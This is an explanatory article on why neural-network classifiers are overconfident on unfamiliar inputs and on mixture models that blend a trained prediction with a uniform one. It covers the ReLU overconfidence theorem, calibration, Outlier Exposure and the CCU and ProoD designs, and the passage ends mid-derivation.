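# How classifiers should represent confidence on novel inputs: models that mix a trained prediction with a uniform one

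## Why ordinary classifiers are confident on inputs they have never seen

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "truck", or match a message to one of the requests a chatbot can handle. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and output a probability for every class. When such a classifier is given an input unlike anything in its training data, it still outputs a full set of probabilities, and one of them is often high. Researchers disagree about what those probabilities should be.

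### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier with K known classes produces K real numbers, one per class, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all K results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which after division give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest probability, here 0.67, is the classifier's confidence.

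Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of −98, −99 and −100 give the same three probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0. Even if the lower scores indicated that no known class fits the input, normalization would discard that information. Because the K probabilities must sum to one, all of the probability goes to known classes. The closest the output can come to marking an input as unfamiliar is the uniform prediction, 1/K for each class. Even that is ambiguous, since a two-class classifier would also output 0.5 and 0.5 for a familiar input that lies between the classes.

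Classifiers rarely make uniform predictions unless they are trained to. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. When they fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

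The format is based on the assumption that inputs in use come from the same source as the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-world assumption. Inputs from that source are in-distribution, and inputs from any other source are outliers, or out-of-distribution.

### Checking a stated confidence

A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8 should be correct. If only 70 are correct, the classifier is overconfident by 0.1. The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps,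 weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

A predictor can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that a predictor can achieve perfect calibration by ignoring its input and predicting according to how common each class is. On a collection that is half cats and half dogs, it would always output 0.5 for each class, which is calibrated but doesn't help tell them apart.

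Proper scoring rules close that loophole. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the distribution from which the outcome really comes, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Two such rules dominate work on classifiers, both written here so that lower is better:

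- Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. A prediction of 0.8 for "cat" costs 0.22 if the animal is a cat and 1.61 if it is a dog.
- The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The same prediction costs 0.08 if the animal is a cat and 1.28 if it is a dog.

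Suppose such animals are cats 80% of the time. A classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 then has an average log loss of 0.50, and one that gives it 0.99 has an average log loss of 0.93. Their average Brier scores are 0.32 and 0.39. Overconfidence worsens both scores, but log loss grows without limit as the probability given to the true class approaches zero, while the Brier score never exceeds 2.

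Another task is to distinguish outliers from in-distribution inputs using a score, and the classifier's own confidence is the obvious candidate. Researchers measure how well a score does this with the AUC, the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier. If two in-distribution images score 0.9 and 0.7 and two outliers score 0.8 and 0.3, the in-distribution image scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%. Random scores would give 50% on average. A second measure, FPR95, is the percentage of outliers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

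The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a good AUC is no evidence that the probabilities themselves are sensible. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit network averaged 91% confidence on noise but still had an AUC of 90%, because it was usually even more confident on real digits. Much of the later argument depends on whether people want a good AUC or sensible probabilities.

### Three kinds of novel input

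How a classifier should respond to a novel input depends on what is new about it. Yang and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs look different but the classes stay the same, from semantic shift, where the classes themselves are new. A pencil sketch of a truck is an example of covariate shift for a classifier trained to recognize trucks only from photographs, and a good classifier should still label it correctly.

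Inputs from new classes can be further divided into near and far outliers. A near outlier resembles a known class, as when a classifier whose list includes "truck" but not "pickup truck" is given a pickup truck. Liu and colleagues take this example from two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred others. A far outlier has nothing to do with the task, like a question about train times sent to a chatbot that handles only weather, or random noise sent to an image classifier.

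One might expect confidence to fall steadily from near outliers to far ones. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and recorded its average confidence on several kinds of image:

| Images shown to the CIFAR-10 network | Average confidence | AUC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own test images | 0.949 | – | – |
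| CIFAR-100 (other objects and animals) | 0.764 | 85.6% | 71.5% |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 85.0% | 78.3% |
| Smoothed random noise | 0.825 | 82.7% | 81.8% |

Noise was the outlier least related to the training images, yet it got the highest confidence, and a threshold that keeps 95% of the real test images also accepts 82% of the noise images. In their digit network, by contrast, confidence was lowest on noise, at 0.463, compared with 0.821 on handwritten letters, 0.654 on clothing and 0.492 on grey photographs. The noise figure is about half of what Hendrycks and Gimpel measured with a different digit network and a different way of generating noise. Ordinary training does not determine how confident a classifier is on far outliers, so the level depends on incidental details of the architecture and data.

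### Why distance from the data can raise confidence

Hein and colleagues also proved that for a large class of networks, those built from the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the problem gets worse as inputs get further from the training data. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

For any input, some units of the network are active (positive) and the rest are at zero. As long as that pattern holds, every layer only multiplies, adds and copies, so the whole network is one affine map, a matrix V times the input plus a fixed vector a. A different pattern gives a different V and a. Because the number of patterns is finite, the network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides and is affine on each, which makes it a piecewise affine function.

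As the factor α grows from zero, the point αx moves in a straight line from the origin through the input x. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so αx can never return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, αx must eventually stay in one.

In that last region, the logit of class k is α times a fixed slope s_k plus a constant, where s_k is the product of row k of V with x. If class m has the largest slope, the gap between its logit and that of any other class k is α(s_m − s_k) plus a constant, which grows without limit as α grows. Softmax gives class m the probability 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over the other classes). Every term in that sum shrinks to zero, so the confidence tends to 1.

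The theorem requires every row of V to be different, so that ties for the largest slope occur only along a vanishingly small set of directions. Hein and colleagues think a normally trained network would almost never break this condition unless its output were constant. The proof uses no facts about the training data, so the runaway confidence comes from the shape of the function, whatever the network has learned.

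Suppose a kitchen scale classifies fruit by weight as lemons (around 100 grams) or grapefruits (around 300 grams), and its logit for grapefruit exceeds its logit for lemon by (weight in grams − 200) / 25.

| On the scale | Logit gap | Output | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 g, between the classes | 0 | either | 0.5 |
| 250 g, a small grapefruit | 2 | grapefruit | 0.88 |
| 300 g, a typical grapefruit | 4 | grapefruit | 0.98 |
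| 1,000 g, a melon | 32 | grapefruit | 0.99999999999999 |
| 0 g, nothing at all | −8 | lemon | 0.9997 |

A classifier trained to tell lemons from grapefruit by weight labels a melon a grapefruit, with more confidence than it has for any real grapefruit, and labels an empty scale a lemon. Its rule is reasonable within the training range, where the heavier the fruit is, the stronger the evidence for grapefruit over lemon. But the logit gap measures only the evidence for one class against the other, and carries no information about whether either class applies.

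The obvious fixes don't work. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all logits by a constant before the softmax. A constant of 10 lowers confidence on the melon to 0.96, but it also lowers confidence on the typical grapefruit to 0.60, and confidence on a five-kilogram pumpkin stays above 0.99999999. Hein and colleagues note that refusing to classify low-confidence inputs also fails, because the classifier's confidence is high on these inputs.

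Softmax alone does not make a classifier confident far from its training data. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, an older design whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, become uncertain there. As the distance from every example grows, the bumps fade to zero, so the logits become equal and the prediction approaches 1/K for each of the K classes. Hein and colleagues left open whether a modern network could have the same property, and Meinke and Hein (2019) later built one that does in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*.

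### How far the result reaches

The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but each pixel in an image must stay between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge this and tested how much the restriction matters. They scaled up random noise images until the CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1, which puts pixels well outside the allowed range. When they clipped the scaled images back to that range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. They also searched for high-confidence inputs by adjusting the pixels of noise images within a limited range. This raised average confidence to 1.000 without producing anything that looked like a known class.

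*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) applies the theorem to networks that predict a patient's future diagnosis, where one of the inputs, time, is unbounded. In its experiments, the predicted probabilities settled at their limiting values only a few years beyond the observations.

The theorem does not cover the smoother activation functions that many current networks use instead of ReLU, but the growth seems to carry over. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small networks to fit a parabola using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models. Outside the training range, the outputs of 14 networks grew without limit in both directions. The output of the other levelled off on one side because all its input weights were positive after training. These networks output a plain number without a softmax, so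 the experiment bears on the growth of logits and only indirectly on confidence.

Layer normalisation is a more serious limit. This step, which most large networks now include, rescales a layer's values to a standard size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, a single such step keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data. If this carries over to classifiers, their confidence has a ceiling below 1, but the ceiling can be very close to 1. With two classes, a logit gap capped at 10 still allows a confidence of 0.99995.

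The strongest evidence on the other side comes from experiments by Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023). In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, they tested image and text networks on eight datasets and found that as inputs became less familiar, predictions drifted towards a constant, the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that constant is the frequency of each class in the training data. They trace the drift to the inner layers, where unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals, so the network's fixed terms dominate the output. With ten equally common classes, the constant is the uniform prediction. But if the training data has nine healthy scans for every diseased one, the constant is 90% "healthy", so the network can still be confident on an unfamiliar scan.

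The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different kinds of change to an input. The theorem concerns an input multiplied by ever larger numbers. Kang and colleagues rotated digits, added noise and swapped photographs for sketches, which changes what an image contains far more than how large its values are. They also report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and the drift can be very incomplete, since a confidence of 0.825 on noise is still far from 0.1. Rocha and colleagues reconcile the findings partly by noting that softmax outputs cannot diverge, but this explains less, because the theorem itself predicts outputs that level off at 1.

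Overconfidence on familiar data is also no longer the rule. Guo and colleagues found it throughout the networks of 2017, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image models were underconfident on data like their training data. The newer models were also better calibrated than older ones when images were corrupted or unusually hard. Standard recalibration improved calibration on familiar images but could worsen it under severe corruption. All the test images belonged to classes the models knew, so these results provide little evidence about confidence on images of anything else.

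### One tractor, four answers

An ordinary classifier with ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) might output "truck" at 0.95 when shown a tractor. People seriously defend four views of what it should output instead. The numbers below are only illustrations.

On one view, a ten-class classifier shown a tractor, which belongs to none of its classes, should assign each class a probability of 0.1 because there are no grounds for preferring any of them. Mixture models produce this output by blending the trained prediction with a uniform one, giving the uniform prediction more weight the less familiar the input seems.

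Another option is to add an eleventh output for "none of these". The classifier can then assign 0.9 to it and divide the remaining 0.1 among the known classes.

A third group would let the prediction for a tractor reflect its resemblance to the known classes, with 0.6 for truck, 0.2 for automobile, and very little for frog. A tractor has wheels and an engine, as trucks and automobiles do, and knowing about the resemblance may help someone who must act on the prediction.

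The last answer relies on the fact that many different networks could fit the training data equally well. If one of them gives the tractor 0.9 for truck, another 0.9 for automobile and a third 0.9 for ship, their average puts about 0.31 on each. The confidence is low because the networks favor different classes and the training data can't settle which network is right.

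## The case for a uniform prediction on unrelated inputs

Giving each of the K classes a probability of 1/K is simple when one knows that an input is unrelated to the task. But inputs don't arrive marked as outliers, so a classifier also needs a rule for inputs that may or may not be one. The mixture model supplies that rule:

p(y|x) = p(in|x) × p(y|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x)) × 1/K

Here p(y|x, in) is the trained prediction for class y, and p(in|x) is the estimated probability that the input x is in-distribution. Researchers have derived this formula from probability theory, a worst-case argument and the mathematics of a popular training method. These arguments make different assumptions and don't all support the formula for the same inputs.

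### Averaging over two possible sources

By the law of total probability, the chance of an event is its chance in each possible case, weighted by how likely that case is. Meinke and Hein apply the law to an input that came from one of two sources:

p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) × p(in|x) + p(y|x, out) × p(out|x)

This equation includes p(y|x, out), the distribution of labels for outliers. Meinke and Hein grant that it may seem strange for outliers to have labels at all. They set this term to 1/K for every class because outliers typically have no relation to the task. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) make the same choice for the ProoD model, on the grounds that an unrelated input is as uninformative about the classes as an input can be. This is the unrelated-outlier assumption, and the rest of the formula follows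 from the laws of probability.

Suppose a classifier has ten classes and its trained prediction for some image is "truck" at 0.97. The mixture's confidence then depends on how likely the image is to be in-distribution:

| Probability that the image is in-distribution | Share from the trained prediction | Share from the uniform prediction | Confidence in "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.960 | 0.001 | 0.96 |
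| 0.2 | 0.194 | 0.080 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.11 |

"Truck" has the highest probability in every row. Subtracting the mixture's probability for one class from its probability for another cancels the uniform parts and leaves p(in|x) times the difference between the two trained probabilities. As long as p(in|x) is above zero, that difference keeps its sign, so the order of the classes and the classifier's accuracy don't change. Meinke and Hein point out that this holds even if the supposed outliers turn out to belong to the task. The mixture's confidence on them would then be too low, but its top classes would be the same.

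The mixture does change how inputs rank by confidence. A blurry but ordinary truck with a trained confidence of 0.6 and p(in|x) of 0.99 ends up at 0.595, well above the 0.27 in the middle row, although its trained confidence was much lower. Since no trained probability exceeds 1, the mixture's confidence also can't exceed p(in|x) + (1 − p(in|x))/K, which is 0.28 when K is 10 and p(in|x) is 0.2. This limit holds however confident the trained network is, so designers who can bound p(in|x) can also prove limits on the mixture's confidence.

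### What "unrelated" has to mean

Meinke and Hein give one concrete meaning to an outlier's label. In describing how to train their model, they note that one could draw the label at random, with probability 1/K for each class. If someone really did label every outlier this way, the mixture with an accurate p(in|x) would be the true distribution of labels, and no other forecast would have a better expected log loss or Brier score.

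Nobody labels outliers that way in practice. If someone asks a weather chatbot about train times, every class it can choose, such as a temperature request or a storm warning request, is wrong. Strict calibration would require a confidence of 0, but the confidence in the top class can't fall below 1/K. On such inputs, the uniform prediction works better as a convention for expressing ignorance than as a forecast.

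An unrelated input gives no information about the class, so the best forecast is the class frequencies. A uniform prediction is therefore best only if the classes are also equally common. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) suggest in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* that when some classes are much more common than others, a network could output the class frequencies on outliers, though they found the uniform prediction good enough for their own datasets.

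The choice matters for the scan classifier trained on nine healthy patients for every diseased one. If the scan of a patient from the same population is unreadable, 0.9 for "healthy" is a reasonable forecast, because that is the patient's chance of being healthy before anyone looks at the scan. The unrelated-outlier assumption doesn't fit this case, but it does fit a photograph of a dog. There, 0.9 for "healthy" is false reassurance because the photograph shows no patient, while 0.5 for each class at least looks like a failure to answer.

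Another common defense is based directly on ignorance. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) reason that if an input is unknown, nothing is known about which classes it relates to, so the output should have maximum entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution over K classes.

A problem with this argument is that the result depends on how the designers chose the classes. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, so a uniform prediction for a tractor implies a 0.6 probability that it is an animal. If the designers had merged the six animal classes into one, that probability would be 0.2. One reply is that the probabilities for an unrelated input aren't meant as beliefs about what the input is. That seems right for random noise, but it is harder to accept for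 a tractor, which anyone can see is a vehicle.

### The worst-case argument

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) does not assume that outlier labels are random. The training data gives no information about labels outside the region it covers, so those labels could follow any distribution. A cautious designer can still choose the prediction with the smallest worst-case expected loss, which is called the minimax solution. The paper describes this as a game in which the model chooses its probabilities and an opponent, called nature, picks the label distribution that maximizes the model's expected loss.

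With two classes the proof takes a few lines. Let the model give the first class probability q and the second 1 − q.

- If the first class is true, the Brier score is (1 − q)² + (1 − q)² = 2(1 − q)². If the second is true, it is 2q².
- Nature may mix the two outcomes in any proportion, but the average of two numbers is never larger than the larger one. The worst expected score is therefore 2 times the square of q or of 1 − q, whichever is larger.
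- The larger of q and 1 − q is smallest when they are equal, at q = 0.5, where the worst score is 0.5.

The same steps work for log loss. The worst-case loss is minus the logarithm of the smaller probability, and it is lowest, at 0.69, when q = 0.5. A model that gives one class a probability of 0.97 can get a Brier score as high as 1.88 and a log loss as high as 3.51.

The result extends to any number of classes, K. Every prediction gives at least one class a probability of 1/K or less, and if that class is the true one, the log loss is at least ln K. The uniform prediction is the only one whose log loss never exceeds ln K. For the Brier score, the corresponding figure is 1 − 1/K. With ten classes, these worst-case losses are 2.30 and 0.9, and the uniform prediction incurs exactly those losses whichever class is true.

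Liu and colleagues (2022) prove a more general version for Bregman scores, a family that includes both of these rules. Their proof uses a theorem from *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004). Under certain regularity conditions, if the possible label distributions form a convex set, meaning that any average of two members is also a member, then the member with the highest entropy is also the minimax prediction. If the label distribution is unrestricted, the set contains every distribution over the K classes, and the uniform one has the highest entropy. The maximum-entropy rule therefore protects against the worst case, a purpose that the appeal to ignorance does not give it.

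Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion is cautious. It assumes that nature is an adversary and that the classes are semantically distinct, so the true probability always falls on something very different from the model's answer. Their example is a classifier for cancer prognosis, where the right answer for an unfamiliar case might be another type of cancer that needs a completely different treatment. They concede that a non-uniform prediction is still sensible for near outliers such as pickup trucks, but their analysis doesn't cover such cases.

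A uniform prediction can do much worse than an informed one. Suppose that, if people had to file pickup trucks under one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they would choose "truck" 95% of the time and spread the rest evenly. A model that predicted those frequencies would have an average log loss of 0.31, while the uniform prediction would have 2.30. The minimax rule doesn't account for how likely the worst case is, so following it means accepting a large, predictable loss to avoid a rare one. Grünwald and Dawid decline to endorse the minimax approach and warn that it has problems. The argument for a uniform prediction is strongest where mistakes are dangerous and nobody has any idea what the outliers will be like.

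### Inputs that might be either

Liu and colleagues state their solution as the mixture formula, with the probability that an input is in-domain as the weight. But their proof divides all possible inputs into two non-overlapping domains, one that the training data covers and one that it doesn't, and minimizes the worst-case loss in each separately. Each input lies in only one domain, so it gets either the trained prediction or the uniform one, and its weight is 1 or 0. The probability in the proof is the share of all inputs that fall inside the training domain, and it doesn't affect the best prediction for any particular input.

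The proof therefore supports the two extremes of the mixture but doesn't establish the 0.27 in the middle row of the table. Liu and colleagues use the mixture to argue that a good model must be able to judge whether an input belongs to the training domain, and don't offer it as a practical algorithm. They built a network, SNGP, that judges this by the input's distance from the training data.

Grünwald and Dawid's theorem also applies when p(in|x) is between 0 and 1. Take the image with a trained confidence of 0.97 in "truck" and p(in|x) of 0.2, and suppose that the trained prediction is correct whenever the image is in-distribution. Nature then controls only how the other 0.8 of the probability is distributed, so the true probability of "truck" can't fall below 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.194. The allowed distributions still form a convex set, so a worst-case reasoner should predict the one with the highest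 entropy. This is the most even one, with 0.194 for "truck" and about 0.09 for each of the other nine classes.

The strict worst-case prediction gives "truck" a probability of 0.19, and the mixture gives it 0.27. When p(in|x) is 0.99, both give about 0.96. When it is 0.01, the worst-case prediction is exactly uniform, while the mixture still gives "truck" slightly more than the other classes. The gap arises because nature, in the strict game, steers outliers away from the class the trained network ranks highest, whereas the mixture spreads outlier labels evenly over all the classes.

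One can still combine the two arguments by using the worst case to choose a uniform prediction for outliers, then averaging it with the trained prediction by the law of total probability. This procedure is sensible and, unlike the strict solution, always keeps the trained network's top class. But for an input of uncertain origin, the justification comes from the averaging, which assumes that outlier labels are spread evenly.

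### Teaching a network to be uncertain

Neither argument explains how to obtain a network that behaves this way. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed changing the training objective. Their confidence loss is the ordinary log loss on labelled examples plus a constant times a measure of how far the network's output is from uniform on surrogate outliers. These are examples that stand in for the unknown ones the network will meet in use.

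The outlier term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect training, it equals the log loss averaged over all K classes, treating each in turn as the true class. With ten classes, this average is ln 10, or 2.30, for a uniform output. It is 5.14 for an output that gives one class a probability of 0.97 and spreads the rest evenly, because each of the other nine classes then has a probability of only 0.003. Dhamija and colleagues arrived at the same outlier term in work on open-set recognition, the problem of classifying images when some belong to no known class, and proved that the uniform output minimizes it.

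Finding the outliers is difficult because the space of possible ones is practically endless. Lee and colleagues illustrated this with two clusters of points in a square 100 units wide. When they scattered 100 outliers over the whole square, the network remained overconfident in areas near the clusters. When they drew the 100 outliers from a smaller square, 40 units wide, around the clusters, the network was confident only on the clusters and close to uniform everywhere else. They concluded that outliers near the training data are the most useful, and trained a second network to generate them.

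Hendrycks and colleagues found that the outliers did not need to be generated. Their method, Outlier Exposure, uses the same kind of loss with a large and varied collection of real examples. For small photographs, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, after removing images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. For larger photographs, they used images from about 22,000 ImageNet categories, and for text, they used sentences from Wikipedia. In most of the image experiments, they took a trained network and trained it for ten more passes over the data with the outlier term included. Artificially distorted images worked poorly as outliers because the network quickly memorized the distortion and did not get better at detecting other kinds of outliers.

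Unlike the mixture formula, training can change the network's answers. The formula preserves the top class only if the trained prediction stays fixed, and Outlier Exposure adjusts the weights that produce it. Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weight of the outlier term so that accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that Outlier Exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had shifted. *AOE* (2026) argues that uniform targets also shrink the differences between classes more than good detection requires.

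### Why the same mixture minimizes the loss

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) proved in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the Bayes-optimal prediction for Outlier Exposure, the one that minimizes its expected loss, is the mixture. This holds even though Outlier Exposure has no explicit p(in|x) and nobody designed it as a mixture model.

To see why, consider a single input x that could have come from either source. Let p(x|in) and p(x|out) be the densities of x under the two sources, which measure how often each produces inputs like x. Write q_k for the probability that the network gives class k, and λ for the weight of the outlier term. The contribution of x to the expected loss is

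p(x|in) × [−Σ p(k|x, in) ln q_k] + λ × p(x|out) × [−Σ (1/K) ln q_k]

where both sums run over the K classes. Dividing the expression by p(x|in) + λ p(x|out) doesn't change which output minimizes it, because that number doesn't depend on the output. The weights on the two brackets then become w and 1 − w, where

w = p(x|in) / (p(x|in) + λ p(x|out))

By Bayes' rule, w is the probability that x is in-distribution when there are λ outliers for every in-distribution input. In other words, w is p(in|x). Collecting the terms for each class gives

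−Σ s_k ln q_k, with s_k = p(in|x) × p(k|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x)) × 1/K

This is the expected log loss of the output q when the true class follows the distribution s. Log loss is strictly proper, so the only minimum is at q = s, which is the mixture. Bitterwolf and colleagues get the same result with a Lagrange multiplier, a constant β that makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative −s_k/q_k + β to zero gives q_k = s_k/β, and because the q_k and the s_k both sum to one, β must be 1.

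The proof also relates λ to how common outliers are. At the optimum, a λ of 0.5 corresponds to one input in three being an outlier, and a λ of 1 corresponds to one in two. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, after experiments on validation data.

The theorem has two limits. First, it describes an ideal network with unlimited data, and Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that real training may approach this ideal extremely slowly. Still, they found that Outlier Exposure and models that estimate p(in|x) separately detect outliers about equally well when trained in the same way, as one would expect if both approximate the same quantities. Second, p(in|x) here compares the training data with the surrogate outliers, so the loss doesn't constrain the output where neither source produces inputs. A ReLU network trained with Outlier Exposure can therefore still become highly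 confident far from all its data, and Meinke and Hein modelled the two densities explicitly to rule that out.

The mixture also hides information that a network may have. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side has a national design and the other is the same everywhere. A perfect classifier with K countries outputs 1/K for each when shown a photograph of the common side, because it fits all of them equally well. A perfect mixture model also outputs 1/K for each when shown a poker chip, because the chip isn't a euro coin. The two outputs are identical, although coins and poker chips are easy to tell apart. If the trained prediction is already uniform, p(in|x) drops out of the formula, and further training on poker chips can't restore it.

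A single output is ambiguous in less extreme cases too. A confidence of 0.27 might mean that the trained confidence is 0.97 but the image is probably an outlier, or that the trained confidence is 0.27 and the image is certainly familiar. A model that computes p(in|x) separately can report it alongside the trained confidence, and users can correct p(in|x) if outliers turn out to be rarer or more common than the model's designers assumed.

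### How common outliers are

The correction is simplest in terms of odds. Bayes' rule gives

p(in|x) / p(out|x) = [p(x|in) / p(x|out)] × [p(in) / p(out)]

The first ratio on the right measures how much better x fits the in-distribution source than the outlier source. The second, the prior odds, is the odds that an input is in-distribution before anyone looks at it. The prior odds are 1 if outliers make up half of all inputs, and 0.99/0.01 = 99 if they make up 1%. As long as each source keeps producing the same kinds of input, the first ratio doesn't change, so going from 50% outliers to 1% multiplies every input's odds of being in-distribution by 99.

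For the image with p(in|x) of 0.2, the odds rise from 0.25 to 24.75, which corresponds to a probability of 0.96. The mixture's confidence becomes 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.1, or about 0.94. The table repeats the three earlier cases, again with a trained confidence of 0.97 and ten classes:

| In-distribution probability if 50% are outliers | Confidence | In-distribution probability if 1% are outliers | Confidence |
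|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.9999 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.54 |

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) derives the general rule for any number of categories, which is to multiply each probability by the ratio of the category's new frequency to its old one and then rescale the results to sum to one. Here the products are 0.2 × 0.99/0.5 = 0.396 for "in-distribution" and 0.8 × 0.01/0.5 = 0.016 for "outlier". Dividing 0.396 by their sum again gives 0.96.

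ProoD includes this correction. Its outlier detector produces one logit, which is the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by 99 means adding ln 99, about 4.6, to the logit. Meinke and colleagues train the detector as if half of all inputs were outliers, which they call highly conservative, and then add a shift. They used shifts of 3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 4 for a set of animal photographs from ImageNet, which correspond to outlier rates of about 4.7%, 0.7% and 1.8%. They had no real rates to aim for, so they chose the shifts by how well the resulting models separated surrogate outliers from familiar images. They kept the shift out of training because training would keep increasing it to raise confidence on familiar images, and ProoD would lose its guarantees.

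How much a mixture model lowers its confidence depends heavily on its prior probability that an input is an outlier. With ten classes and a trained confidence of 0.97, the mixture's confidence falls below 0.5 only when p(in|x) is below 0.46. If half of all inputs are outliers, this happens once an input is about 1.2 times as likely under the outlier source as under the in-distribution source. If 1% are outliers, the input has to be about 116 times as likely. A detector may reach that ratio on random noise, but rarely on near outliers such as pickup trucks.

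It would be better to set the prior to the expected share of outliers than to raise it just to lower the model's confidence, because a raised prior leaves the model poorly calibrated. If 1% of inputs are really outliers and the prior is set to 50%, the images to which the model gives a confidence of 0.27 in the example are trucks about 93% of the time. Meinke and Hein suggest something close to raising the prior when they write that the prior odds should in principle reflect the harm done by overconfident predictions, though they set the odds to 1 in their experiments. It would be better to handle that harm separately, by requiring higher confidence before anyone acts on a prediction.

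Even with an accurate outlier rate, multiplying the odds by a constant is correct only if the outliers seen in use resemble the surrogates on which the detector learned p(x|out). If a model trained on web photographs starts to receive X-rays, the ratio p(x|in)/p(x|out) may be wrong by a different amount for each image, and no single constant would correct them all.

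## Building the mixture explicitly, with guarantees

Outlier Exposure leaves a classifier's output unconstrained on some inputs. To control the output there too, designers can build p(in|x) as a separate part of the model that is simple enough to prove things about. Meinke and Hein did this with their model Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), which guarantees low confidence far from the data. Meinke and colleagues later designed ProoD to add guarantees that hold under small changes to individual outliers.

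### Two density estimates

CCU consists of an ordinary classifier and two density estimates, one for the training data and one for the surrogate outliers. Each estimate is a Gaussian mixture model, which is a sum of bell-shaped curves:

p(x|in) = Σ α_k exp(−d(x, μ_k)² / 2σ_k²)

p(x|out) = Σ β_l exp(−d(x, ν_l)² / 2θ_l²)

Every curve has a centre (μ_k or ν_l), a width (σ_k or θ_l) and a height (α_k or β_l). Meinke and Hein used 100 curves in each estimate. The distance d gives more weight to changes in directions along which the training images hardly vary. They used it instead of the plain distance between pixel values, which is a poor guide to how different two images look.

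Bayes' rule turns the two densities into p(in|x), so the mixture becomes

p(y|x) = [p(x|in) × p(y|x, in) + λ p(x|out) × 1/K] / [p(x|in) + λ p(x|out)]

where λ is again the assumed number of outliers for every in-distribution input.

Meinke and Hein train all three parts together by maximum likelihood, which means searching for the parameters that make the observed images and labels most probable. The log joint probability of an image and its label is log p(y|x) + log p(x). The first term favours correct predictions on training images and uniform ones on surrogates, as Outlier Exposure does. The second fits the bell curves to the two collections. Because the densities also appear in p(y|x), the classifier and the curves influence each other during training.

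Modern generative models describe images far better than 100 bell curves can, but Meinke and Hein knew of no way to control the densities of those models far from the data. The formula for a bell curve, by contrast, gives its density at any distance.

### Why the outlier curves must be wider

The guarantee rests on one constraint: every outlier curve must be wider than every in-distribution curve. With a single curve of each kind and a shared centre, the ratio of the densities at distance d is

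p(x|in) / p(x|out) = (α/β) × exp(−(d²/2) × (1/σ² − 1/θ²))

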